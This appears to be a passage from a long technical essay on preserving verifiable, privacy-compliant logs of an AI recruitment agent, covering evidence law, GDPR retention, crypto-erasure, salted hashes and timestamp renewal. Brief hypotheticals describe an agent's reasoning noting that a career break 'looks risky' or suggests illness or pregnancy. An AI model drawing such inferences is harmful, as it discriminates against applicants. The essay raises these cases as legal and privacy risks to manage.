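A log therefore rarely needs cryptographic proof to be admitted as evidence. Such proof matters more when the other side has reason to distrust whoever keeps the log. An applicant who accuses a staffing firm of rewriting its records has little reason to believe a certificate signed by one of the firm's employees.

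### Horizon

The Horizon scandal in Britain shows how badly courts can go wrong when they rely on computer records. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, recorded the transactions of post office branches from 1999. When it showed that money was missing, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system, according to the Law Gazette.

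Fujitsu kept an archive of the branches' transactions, and the Post Office could request extracts from it. Fujitsu employees told courts that the company calculated a checksum, a value with much the same purpose as a digest, when it archived a file and checked that value when it retrieved the file. A match could not show that the figures were right when Fujitsu archived them.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's records of known errors were important evidence because they showed what had gone wrong. For an agent, the equivalent records would be bug reports, failed tool calls and a list of every person or program able to act through its account.

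In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Much of the useful transaction data had survived in an archive, but in many of those cases the Post Office had not obtained it or had not disclosed it to the defendants. A longer retention period would not have helped those subpostmasters.

Hardly any official records seem to have survived from Capture, an earlier system that ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when he first raised the issue, the Post Office said it had no information on Capture. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. One person whose conviction is under appeal has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reported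 in June that the Post Office was still contesting Capture appeals, about three decades after the system came into use.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, partly because sound prosecutions might fail on a technicality. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not.

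A defendant can challenge that presumption, but subpostmasters needed the error records to do so, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held them. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blames the injustice on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and doubts that changing the presumption would have prevented it. Disclosure was a large part of the failure. But a requirement to show that Horizon worked would have made the Post Office look for the error records itself, without waiting for a defendant to ask for records she did not know existed.

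The presumption remains in force in December 2026. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment that would have abolished it, after a minister indicated that the government would act through court rules. The minister had also sent peers a comparison with other countries. According to that comparison, as reported by Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output.

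The proposed court rules are more modest than the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging compliance with conditions the law already sets. The committee also worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

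Those changes did not appear in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October. The changes also would not settle what happens in civil courts, where a dispute over a staffing agent would normally be heard. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, asked the minister to deal with the civil rules as well.

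### When the firm must stop deleting

In US federal courts, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. Robinson (2026) points out that the fullest account of an incident involving an agent may be in data that the company neither routinely keeps nor monitors. A legal hold may therefore have to cover systems that the legal department does not know about.

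Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court can do when a company loses electronic data. It applies only if the company should have preserved the data, lost it because it failed to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company, only if there is proof that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data.

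Suppose the staffing firm deletes records from January 2028 in July 2029, when they are 18 months old:

| What happened | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| An applicant's lawyer first writes in September 2029, and the firm had no earlier reason to expect a claim | No sanction |
| The lawyer writes in June 2029, but nobody tells the IT department to stop the nightly deletion | Measures to repair the harm, if the loss damaged her case |
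| The lawyer writes in June 2029, and a manager lets the deletion run in order to get rid of the records | Possibly a presumption against the firm, or defeat |

When Epic Games sued Google in an antitrust case, Google's chat system was automatically deleting many messages after 24 hours, and the company left employees to decide whether to keep them. In 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer that the missing messages would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic.

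In 2013 the Post Office began holding weekly calls to gather reports of Horizon faults. That August, Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised on its prosecutions, wrote that he had learned of an instruction to shred the minutes. He advised that the Post Office had a duty to record and keep such material.

French law has no close equivalent of Rule 37(e), but under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure a judge can order a firm to preserve or hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins. The applicant needs a legitimate reason for wanting the evidence.

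To show that the agent treated her differently, the applicant needs the records of other people who applied for the same job, so a hold on only her own 50 records would be too narrow. The hold should also cover the matching gateway and authorization logs, the prompt and model versions, and any decryption keys that the firm would otherwise destroy on a schedule. A hold can conflict with other people's privacy, as the 2025 court order to preserve ChatGPT logs did.

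### Is it safer to keep the log or delete it?

Some lawyers prefer short retention because a company can be made to disclose whatever it keeps. A long log may contain a careless remark in the agent's reasoning text, such as a comment that a career break looks risky. It may also let one applicant's lawyer find thousands of others with the same complaint. Searching and reviewing the log costs money even if the company wins. Robinson notes that agent logs are not automatically subject to disclosure, since a court also considers whether they are relevant and whether the request is proportionate, but a company cannot count on a court refusing the request.

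How much the firm gains by deleting records depends on who has to prove the case. Suppose ten applicants sue four years after their rejections, and each presents enough facts that the firm must justify its decision. The agent had lawful reasons in eight of the cases. The firm should win about eight if it kept a record of those reasons, but it may lose all ten if it didn't. Clients who sue for breach of contract, however, generally have to prove the breach themselves. If the firm was at fault in two of ten such cases, missing records may help it even in those two.

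A US company that deletes its logs on a fixed schedule, before it has reason to expect a claim, therefore takes a fairly small risk, at least where the claimant has to prove the case. A French recruitment firm takes a larger risk, because a tribunal can rule against it for lack of proof even if it deleted the records in good faith. Software manufacturers in the EU face a similar problem under the Product Liability Directive.

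The staffing firm should keep a compact record of each decision for at least five years. The record should include the score, the criteria, the model and prompt versions, and the name of anyone who approved the decision. Five years would not cover an applicant who first learns of discrimination in the fifth year and sues in the ninth. Covering her would mean keeping records for almost a decade on every applicant, most of whom will never complain.

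## Keeping the proof while erasing personal data

Keeping decision records for five years would help the staffing firm answer a French discrimination claim, but most of the applicants in those records will never sue, and the GDPR limits how long the firm may keep their personal data. That limit applies only to personal data, so a well-designed log lets the firm erase an applicant's data and keep the values that show nobody has altered the log.

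### Why an agent's records reveal so much

An ordinary access log might show only that a recruiter opened file 881 at 10:02. An AI agent's record of the same step usually contains the file itself, because the language model had to read it. Most agents send the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If an agent opens a CV in the first of 50 steps, up to 50 records may contain a copy, so deleting one record could leave copies in as many as 49 others.

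The reasoning text can add things the applicant never told the firm, such as a note that a two-year gap in her CV suggests an illness or a pregnancy. The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that such rules also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. The records describe other people too, such as referees, former managers and the recruiters who approve the agent's work.

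### What the GDPR allows

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the firm must collect personal data for a stated purpose (purpose limitation), hold no more than that purpose requires (minimisation) and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period, so the firm must choose one and be able to justify it. Breaching these principles can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

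The firm has several purposes, and they do not all justify keeping the same data:

| Purpose | Data the firm needs | Period it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the AI Act's minimum | The log entries under its control | 6 months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it |
| Finding faults in the agent | Prompts, outputs and reasoning text | About 18 months |
| Defending a discrimination claim in France | Score, criteria, versions and approver | At least 5 years |

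After 18 months, the firm cannot keep the reasoning text just because the score in the same record has three and a half years left in its retention period, so it needs to be able to delete part of a record.

An applicant can also ask for erasure before the period ends. Article 17 gives her that right if, for example, the firm no longer needs her data, or she objects to its use and the firm has no overriding reason to continue. The firm normally has one month to respond. It may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal duty under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

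Suppose the agent rejects an applicant in March 2028, and in June she asks the firm to erase her data. If the AI Act's logging requirement covers the agent, the firm can keep the required log entries until at least September. It can probably keep the score and the criteria for longer because she may still sue, but neither exception is a good reason to keep 50 copies of her CV.

The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025 and still pending, would amend the GDPR. It is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's log duties. The proposal would keep storage limitation and the right to erasure, but it would change the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for one company merely because another could identify the person. That could affect whether digests count as personal data, but the firm should plan under the current GDPR.

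### The French regulator's periods for logs

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives numbers in its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a non-binding recommendation on logs that show which user created, read, changed or deleted personal data. The recommendation does not mention AI agents, but an agent working through a recruiter's account produces much the same kind of log.

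| Situation | Period the CNIL recommends or accepts |
|---|---|
| Most logs | 6 months to 1 year |
| Logs used for internal checks on misuse | Up to 3 years in the most common cases |
| A legal duty, a specific purpose such as managing litigation, or analysis after an attack | Longer, with a documented reason |
| Logs about data that the main system deletes within 6 months | No copy of that data beyond its own deletion date |

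The CNIL still uses the one-year norm in its recommendation on web filtering, which sets a retention period of six months to a year and requires a specific justification for anything longer, according to Mondaq.

An 18-month period therefore needs justification. To keep logs for more than a year for internal checks, a company should show that misuse would endanger the people concerned, for example because it handles sensitive data on a large scale. It should also have written procedures for examining the logs regularly. The staffing firm could make that case if it searches its logs for bias every quarter.

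According to the CNIL, a company cannot justify its log retention period solely by the time prosecutors have to bring charges for misuse of the data. The five-year period for discrimination claims comes from employment law, but a similar objection could apply if the firm cited it to keep entire logs. The firm faces less legal risk if it keeps the compact decision record in a separate archive that only a few people can open.

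CVs have their own retention periods. The CNIL published new guidelines on personnel records on 2 April 2026, and L&E Global's *France* (2026) notes that they cover candidates' CVs. The CNIL previously advised deleting an unsuccessful candidate's file two years after the last contact, so the firm should check its retention schedule against the new guidelines.

To protect the integrity of logs, the CNIL also recommends that companies timestamp and sign them at creation and store them apart from the main system, possibly on equipment where applications can add entries but not overwrite them. The AI Act's log articles require none of this. The CNIL tells companies not to copy the main system's data into the log. If some copying is unavoidable, it suggests pseudonymous identifiers or an automatic purge that preserves the log's integrity.

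### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT logs

A court can override a deletion schedule for millions of people at once. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers sought ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that the model reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats apart or anonymise them.

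By May 2025, OpenAI had not said that it would preserve its output logs. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team were affected, as were most customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API content within 30 days. Agents usually reach their models through an API, so CVs handled by a recruitment agent running on OpenAI's models that summer could have stayed in storage long after the recruiter expected them to be deleted.

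In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that people trust ChatGPT with details of their household budgets, relationships and a relative's illness, and that businesses trust it with trade secrets. It also said the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the billions of chats it had kept. Judge Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright.

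European users' data was a particular difficulty because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US court order does not qualify. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims, but that probably does not cover the data of millions of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The parties settled the dispute in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 website domains, wherever the requests came from.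 OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the stored data.

The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and eventually received a sample of 20 million. That sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary and deleted chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. It therefore does not include the chats that OpenAI had to save from deletion in 2025.

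OpenAI (2025) also appealed the order to hand over the sample, arguing that more than 99.99% of it was unrelated to the claims. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after removing identifying details, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

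Removing those details caused another dispute. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI first delivered the 20 million logs in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

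The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because they had disappeared. OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. OpenAI's case supports that advice, because the exemption for European data was practical only if OpenAI could tell where each request came from. The staffing firm would want to be able to pause deletion for one vacancy without pausing it for the rest.

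### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

A company can keep its data out of such disputes by agreeing with the model provider on zero data retention. OpenAI never logs prompts or answers under its version, so the preservation order did not affect customers with this agreement.

Such a contract leaves one fewer copy of every CV outside the staffing firm's control. It also removes the provider's copies of the model calls, which are the best independent check on the firm's own log. If an applicant then accuses the firm of inventing a model's answer, there is no outside copy to settle the dispute.

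The provider also can't search the traffic months later, as Anthropic did, or run an improved monitor on it, though a monitor can still check each call as it happens.

Anthropic no longer offers this choice for its strongest models, since it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Keeping the traffic that long helps the provider catch misuse quickly, but it does little for an investigator who starts late. On both discovery curves with a two-month median, about two-thirds or more of incidents are still undiscovered after a month. If the firm keeps its own outside log of model calls instead, that log will be full of personal data.

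### Destroying the key and keeping the chain

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs, and adds a row to its log for every decision. It computes each row's chain value as follows:

```
row hash = SHA-256( previous row hash, sequence number,
                    decision fields and content digests )
```

The message text, tool arguments and results are stored in separate encrypted columns. The formula does not include these columns, so clearing them does not break the chain.

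The paper calls this crypto-erasure, but its routine deletes the encrypted text rather than a key. The gateway encrypts everything under one master key, which can still decrypt the applicant's data in a backup made before the deletion. The firm could destroy the master key, but that would also erase every other applicant's data.

Separate keys solve this problem. The firm could adapt the design like this:

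1. When the agent acts, the logging software creates a random key and a random value called a salt.
2. It hashes the salt and the payload together and puts the digest into the chain, along with the time, the tool and the decision.
3. It encrypts the payload and the salt under the new key, and stores that key in a separate system.
4. On the due date, it destroys the key and deletes the encrypted payload. It then adds a row to the chain with the record's number, the date and the rule that required the erasure.

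Old backups may still contain the encrypted payload, but nobody can open it. Here is the record of one rejection email before and after erasure at 18 months:

| Part of the record | 14 March 2028 | After 14 September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Row number, time and tool | 8114302, 10:02:14, send_email | Unchanged |
| Decision | Allowed | Unchanged |
| Recipient and text of the email | Encrypted, readable with the key | Deleted, and unreadable in backups |
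| Salt | Encrypted with the email | Lost with the email |
| Key | In the key store | Destroyed |
| Digest of salt and email | Starts 7be1 | Unchanged |
| Chain value | Starts c40d | Unchanged |
| Erasure entry | None | A new row with the date and the rule |

An auditor in 2030 can recompute the chain and compare it with a digest that an outsider has held since March 2028. She can then confirm that the agent sent an email at 10:02 and that the gateway allowed it. If the firm also anchored the erasure entry soon after making it, she can check whether the data was erased on schedule or, for example, the day after a complaint.

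She would need better proof of who authorised the email than *aiAuthZ* provides. Its gateway checks users' messages with a secret key that the user and the gateway share, so the gateway could forge a message. The paper acknowledges that this check convinces the operator but not an outsider who distrusts the operator. A signature made with a private key that only the user holds would solve this, because the gateway could not forge it.

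The firm could create two keys for each application, or 4,000 a day instead of 100,000. One key would encrypt the CV, prompts and reasoning text, and the firm would destroy it after 18 months. The other would encrypt the score and criteria, and the firm would destroy it after five years. The firm could answer a request for erasure by destroying one or both keys. The score and the reasoning text would need separate digests, each with its own salt, so that the firm could still prove the score after erasing the reasoning text.

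The keys must be independent of one another. With batch keys like those of Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying a single record's key does not erase the record while the batch key survives. Backups of the key store also preserve destroyed keys, so if the firm keeps backups for 90 days, the erasure takes full effect 90 days late. A legal hold must also stop the destruction of keys, and losing a key by accident erases data as thoroughly as destroying it on purpose.

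Once the chain values cover readable text, the firm cannot remove that text without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each row includes the reason for a decision, and one of the paper's example refusals contains the file's full path. If the gateway refused access to a file named after an applicant, her name would therefore enter the log. To avoid this, the rows should identify applicants only by random record numbers. The firm can keep a separate table that links those numbers to applicants, and delete an applicant's line when it destroys her last key.

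### Why the digest needs a secret salt

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can guess an input, hash it and compare the result. This is easy when there are few possible inputs. *aiAuthZ* describes plain digests of the content, with no salt. Suppose the agent grades each applicant from 0 to 3, and the chain contains the plain SHA-256 digest of the grade, starting d4735e3a. Someone who has only the chain can compute all four possibilities:

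| Grade | SHA-256 digest starts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5feceb66 |
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |

The applicant's grade was 2. The firm may have deleted the grade itself, but it has in effect kept a copy.

Longer values can be just as easy to guess. French mobile numbers start with 06 or 07, followed by eight digits. That allows 200 million numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in under a second. Rejection emails usually follow a template. If only the name and the vacancy change, someone with a list of 10,000 names and 200 vacancies needs at most two million guesses to find out who received which email.

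A salt prevents this by adding something that nobody can guess:

```
digest = SHA-256( salt || payload )
```

A random 16-byte salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values for each grade. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take around 10^19 years.

The salt has to be secret, because an attacker who can read it needs only four guesses to find the grade. Websites often store salts next to the digests of their users' passwords, which stops an attacker from using one precomputed list against everyone but would not protect a value with so few possibilities. The firm should therefore encrypt the salt along with the payload and destroy both together.

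Each payload also needs a new salt. If the firm used one salt for all its records, two applicants with the same grade would have the same digest, and a single leak would expose every grade to guessing.

### Is the remaining digest personal data?

If the digest that remains is still personal data, the GDPR's storage limit applies to the chain too. The Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* of 4 September 2025 is the best guide to whether it is. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, which did not have the list linking codes to names.

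The court held that coded data is personal data only for holders who have means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The board could still identify the commenters, so their comments remained personal data in its hands. When it collected the data, it should have assessed from its own position whether it had to tell them about Deloitte.

Applied to the rejection email, the likely answers are:

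| Who holds the digest | What else they hold | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, before erasure | The email, the key and the table of applicants | Yes |
| The firm, after erasing only the email | A mail gateway log with the recipient and time | Yes |
| The firm, after erasing every link to her | A salted digest, a time and a tool name | Probably not |
| A time-stamping authority | One Merkle root for the whole day | Almost certainly not |

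The firm could easily overlook the gateway log, which shows who received an email at 10:02:15. The agent's row shows that an email left a second earlier, so the two records together could identify the recipient. To break this link, the firm has to apply the same erasure date to the independent records it keeps for checking completeness. Even then, if the firm keeps the score for five years, the whole record remains personal data for that time.

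The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has addressed a similar problem on blockchains, where nobody can delete an entry. Its draft guidelines of April 2025 listed salted or keyed hashes as one way to reduce the risk when personal data must go on a blockchain, according to PPC Land. The board also warned in the draft that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the chain exists indefinitely. The firm should therefore delete encrypted payloads wherever it can reach them, even after destroying the key, and should never put them on a public chain.

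The EDPB finalised its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. Some respondents to the consultation had suggested excluding wallet addresses and transaction identifiers from personal data even if they could single someone out (EDPB, 2026). That would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, whose preamble lists singling out as a means of identification. Guidelines on anonymisation, which may clarify when a digest no longer counts as personal data, were still a draft in August, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

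Until then, the firm should anchor only the Merkle root of a whole day's records. One root covers 100,000 records and identifies nobody. A separate public entry for each rejection would show when the firm had rejected someone, and the firm could never withdraw that entry.

### What nobody can recover

Only someone who still has a text can verify it against its digest. If the applicant claims after September 2029 that the rejection email mentioned her age, the firm cannot refute her with its chain alone.

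Destroying the salt also affects the applicant, who can't match her own copy of the email to the digest without it. The firm could avoid this by hashing the email separately from the agent's reasoning and sending her that email's salt with the rejection. She could then prove what the firm wrote to her for as long as she kept the email and the salt and the chain remained verifiable. The firm would no longer need to keep the email or its salt.

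After erasure, it is also impossible to discover that the payload was false from the start. If Dai and colleagues had kept only digests in their experiment with falsified logs, they could have seen that some digests differed, but not what the software had left out or invented. The firm should therefore finish its comparisons and bias tests before the keys are due to be destroyed, and keep the results without names.

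## Keeping proofs valid as keys and algorithms age

An applicant who keeps her rejection email and its salt can prove what the staffing firm wrote only as long as outsiders can check the firm's log. That check depends on keys, certificates and algorithms, few of which last ten years without maintenance. The firm has to renew a proof before anyone can forge the old one, but it may learn too late that forgery has become possible.

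### One daily root over ten years

Suppose the firm closes its log for 14 March 2028 by computing the Merkle root of the day's 100,000 records. It signs the root with an elliptic-curve key. (Elliptic curves and RSA are the two most common kinds of signature.) A commercial issuer's certificate links the key to the firm, and the same night a time-stamping authority signs the root together with the time. An outsider could then draw these conclusions as the proof ages:

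| Date | Event | From the signature alone | From the signature and the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2029 | The certificate expires | Someone with the key signed the root, perhaps after the expiry date | The root existed on 14 March 2028, while the certificate was valid |
| April 2029 | The firm retires the key | The same, if somebody kept the public key | The same |
| 2031 | A thief finds the private key in an old backup | Nothing about the date; the root may be a forgery | The root is older than the theft |
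| 2033 | The certificate's issuer closes | Nobody can ask the issuer whether it had revoked the certificate | The root is sound if the firm saved the certificate's status in 2028 |
| 2035 | Researchers break elliptic-curve signatures | Nothing | The root is sound if the authority used another algorithm or the firm renewed the timestamp in time |

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), also known as RFC 4998, is an internet standard for proofs that may have to last 30 years or more. It requires archives to preserve the certificates and revocation data that a checker needs. It also lets them record which algorithms experts considered safe at which dates, and gives the example of 1024-bit RSA until 2008. The firm should save all this on the day it gets the timestamp, because nobody may be able to supply it in 2038.

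A firm that loses its private signing key can create a new key pair and continue signing. The loss does not harm old signatures, whereas losing the public key and its certificate would.

A closed issuer can become a danger as well as an inconvenience. For *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) searched 1990s browsers for weak keys and found 512-bit RSA keys belonging to E-Certify, a Canadian issuer that closed long ago. Netscape's browser trusted those keys from 1999 until 2002. McPherrin recovered the private keys in 2026 with free software and a home computer. Anyone who does the same can issue a certificate that appears to come from E-Certify in 1999.

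### Why a stolen key lets a thief backdate entries

A signature does not prove when it was made. Someone who steals the signing key in 2031 can therefore forge a log for 14 March 2028 that gives an applicant a different score, compute a new root and sign it with the stolen key. There would then be two roots for the same date, and both signatures would pass verification.

An outsider can tell the genuine root from the false one by its timestamp. The genuine root's timestamp is from March 2028, and the thief could not get a valid timestamp for the false root before 2031. An outsider who knows when the theft happened can accept every root with an earlier timestamp and doubt the rest. If the firm can't establish the date, as Microsoft could not after the Storm-0558 attack, the doubt extends to every root timestamped on or after the earliest day the theft could have happened.

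The firm can backdate entries in the same way with its own key, so an applicant who suspects the firm of rewriting her record needs a timestamp from someone other than the firm.

### Short-lived keys and keys that change

**Sigstore**, a free service that open-source software projects use to sign their releases, shortens the life of a key to minutes:

1. The signer's program creates a new key pair.
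2. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to that account for ten minutes.
3. The program signs the file and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The program discards the private key.

A checker uses a time from the log or from a time-stamping authority to confirm that the signature was made within those ten minutes. The staffing firm could sign its nightly root this way from an automated account. A thief who broke in three years later would find no key to steal. Taking over the account would let a thief sign new roots, but those roots would appear in the public log with their real dates.

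The method requires evidence of when each signature was made, because the certificate will have expired by the time anyone checks it. The public log also permanently shows which account signed each night. That matters little for a service account, but the firm should not sign under a recruiter's name.

**Forward-secure keys** last longer but change constantly. In the simplest version, which goes back to Schneier and Kelsey's logs, a program computes each day's key from the previous one and then erases the previous one:

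```
key(tomorrow) = SHA-256( key(today) )
```

Because nobody can reverse the hash, a thief who breaks in on 1 June can compute the key for 2 June and every later day, but not the key for 31 May. The system log of many Linux computers has an optional feature that works similarly and changes its key every 15 minutes by default.

In this version, a checker needs the first key, which must stay secret, so the firm has to trust the checker. Forward-secure signatures avoid this problem by using a single public key for all periods. Neither version protects entries made after the break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit for their own recorder, whose new entries can't be trusted once an attacker controls the machine.

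Forward security also depends on the firm erasing its old keys. A firm that secretly keeps its first key can recompute all the others and rewrite any day's records. The method protects the firm against anyone who steals a key, but it does little for an applicant who distrusts the firm.

### Timestamps, and why they age too

A timestamp from an outside authority guards against both the thief and the dishonest operator, so it is the most important of these protections for a disputed log. But the timestamp is itself a signature, so a thief can steal the authority's key, its certificate will expire, and researchers may break its algorithm.

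The worst case is the theft of a timestamping authority's private key. Under the 2001 timestamping protocol, no timestamp from that authority can then be trusted, even a genuine one issued before the theft. The protocol suggests getting timestamps from two authorities as a precaution. If an authority retires a key that hasn't been stolen, its old timestamps remain valid.

The firm usually has some warning before a timestamp expires or its algorithms become too weak, so it can get a new timestamp before the old one fails. Gondrom and colleagues describe two ways to do this, timestamp renewal for an ageing signature or certificate and hash-tree renewal for an ageing hash function.

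### Renewing a timestamp

Suppose authority A's certificate runs until March 2034. The firm hashes A's timestamp and asks authority B, which uses a newer signature algorithm, to timestamp the digest:

```
14 March 2028      T1 = A's timestamp on the daily root
4 September 2033   T2 = B's timestamp on SHA-256(T1)
March 2034         A's certificate expires
14 March 2038      An outsider checks the proof
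```

The outsider works backwards from T2, which is valid in 2038 and so shows that T1 existed on 4 September 2033. On that day A's certificate was valid and nobody could forge A's signature, so T1 is genuine. T1 dates the root to 14 March 2028, and the applicant's record belongs under that root.

Suppose researchers publish a way to forge A's signatures in January 2034 and the firm gets T2 that June. T2 still proves that T1 existed in June 2034, but by then anyone could have forged a T1 dated 2028. No later renewal can fix this, so the standard requires each timestamp to be valid when the next one is issued.

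By September 2033 the firm would have about 2,000 daily timestamps. It can put them all in one Merkle tree and ask B to timestamp the root. Each day's proof then grows by 11 digests, or 352 bytes, plus the new timestamp. The firm doesn't have to open any log entries or CVs. After the renewal, it needs to monitor B's certificate and algorithms instead of A's.

### Renewing the hash tree

A new timestamp cannot rescue a digest that no longer identifies its record. If someone finds a way to create a different record with the same SHA-256 digest, the root of 14 March 2028 could stand for either of them. The firm has to hash the records again with a stronger function, here called H:

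```
h   = H( the record )
ha  = H( all earlier timestamps and proofs for the record )
h'  = H( h || ha )
```

The firm makes the h' values the leaves of a new tree and gets a timestamp on the tree's root. By including ha, the firm ties the new proof to the old one. A checker in 2038 recomputes h' from the record and the old proofs and checks the new timestamp. She then follows the old SHA-256 path, which was sound when the firm renewed the proof, to the 2028 root.

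Bouncy Castle, an open-source cryptography library, has working code for both hash renewal and timestamp renewal. According to its documentation, *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, a program must supply the record itself for a hash renewal, while a timestamp renewal uses only the existing timestamps.

This requirement clashes with erasure. The standard covers only data that the archive has not deleted. If the firm erases emails and reasoning text after 18 months and scores after five years, it could re-hash these parts on 4 September 2033:

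| Part of the record | From March 2028 | From March 2030 | From March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log row | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and criteria | Erased | Yes | Yes |
| Email and reasoning text | Erased | Erased | Yes |

The log row from March 2028 gets a new proof, which also covers the old digest of the email. But if the applicant produces her copy of the email in 2036, matching it to the old digest depends on SHA-256 alone.

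When the agent acts, the firm can hash the salt and the payload twice in case one function is later broken, once with SHA-256 and once with SHA-3, a standard function with a different internal design, and put both digests in the row. This takes little extra work, and an attacker would then need a false email that matches both digests. The firm has to decide this at the start because it can't add the second digest after it has erased the text.

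### A mass renewal in Estonia

Estonians have signed documents with their identity cards since 2002. The older files use a format called DDOC, which relies on the hash function SHA-1. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Estonia's information system authority advised people and institutions to add a new timestamp to their DDOC files. It provided a free program, TeRa, that finds these files on a computer and wraps each one in a new container with a fresh timestamp.

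The new timestamp covered the whole file with a stronger hash function, as in hash-tree renewal, but without using a hash tree. It worked only for people who still had their files and ran the program. For an agent's log, a single operator can renew the timestamps on millions of records at once, which is easier but leaves nobody else to notice if the operator forgets.

Estonia's second problem that year was that the chips in about 750,000 identity cards had created weak RSA keys. An attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public one. The state suspended the certificates in November. Documents people had already signed stayed valid because Estonian signatures include evidence that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

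### When RSA and elliptic curves retire

A log root from March 2028 that has to remain verifiable until March 2038 will still be needed after the signature algorithms most firms use today are due to be officially retired. Large quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so governments want to replace them with post-quantum algorithms, which use different mathematics.

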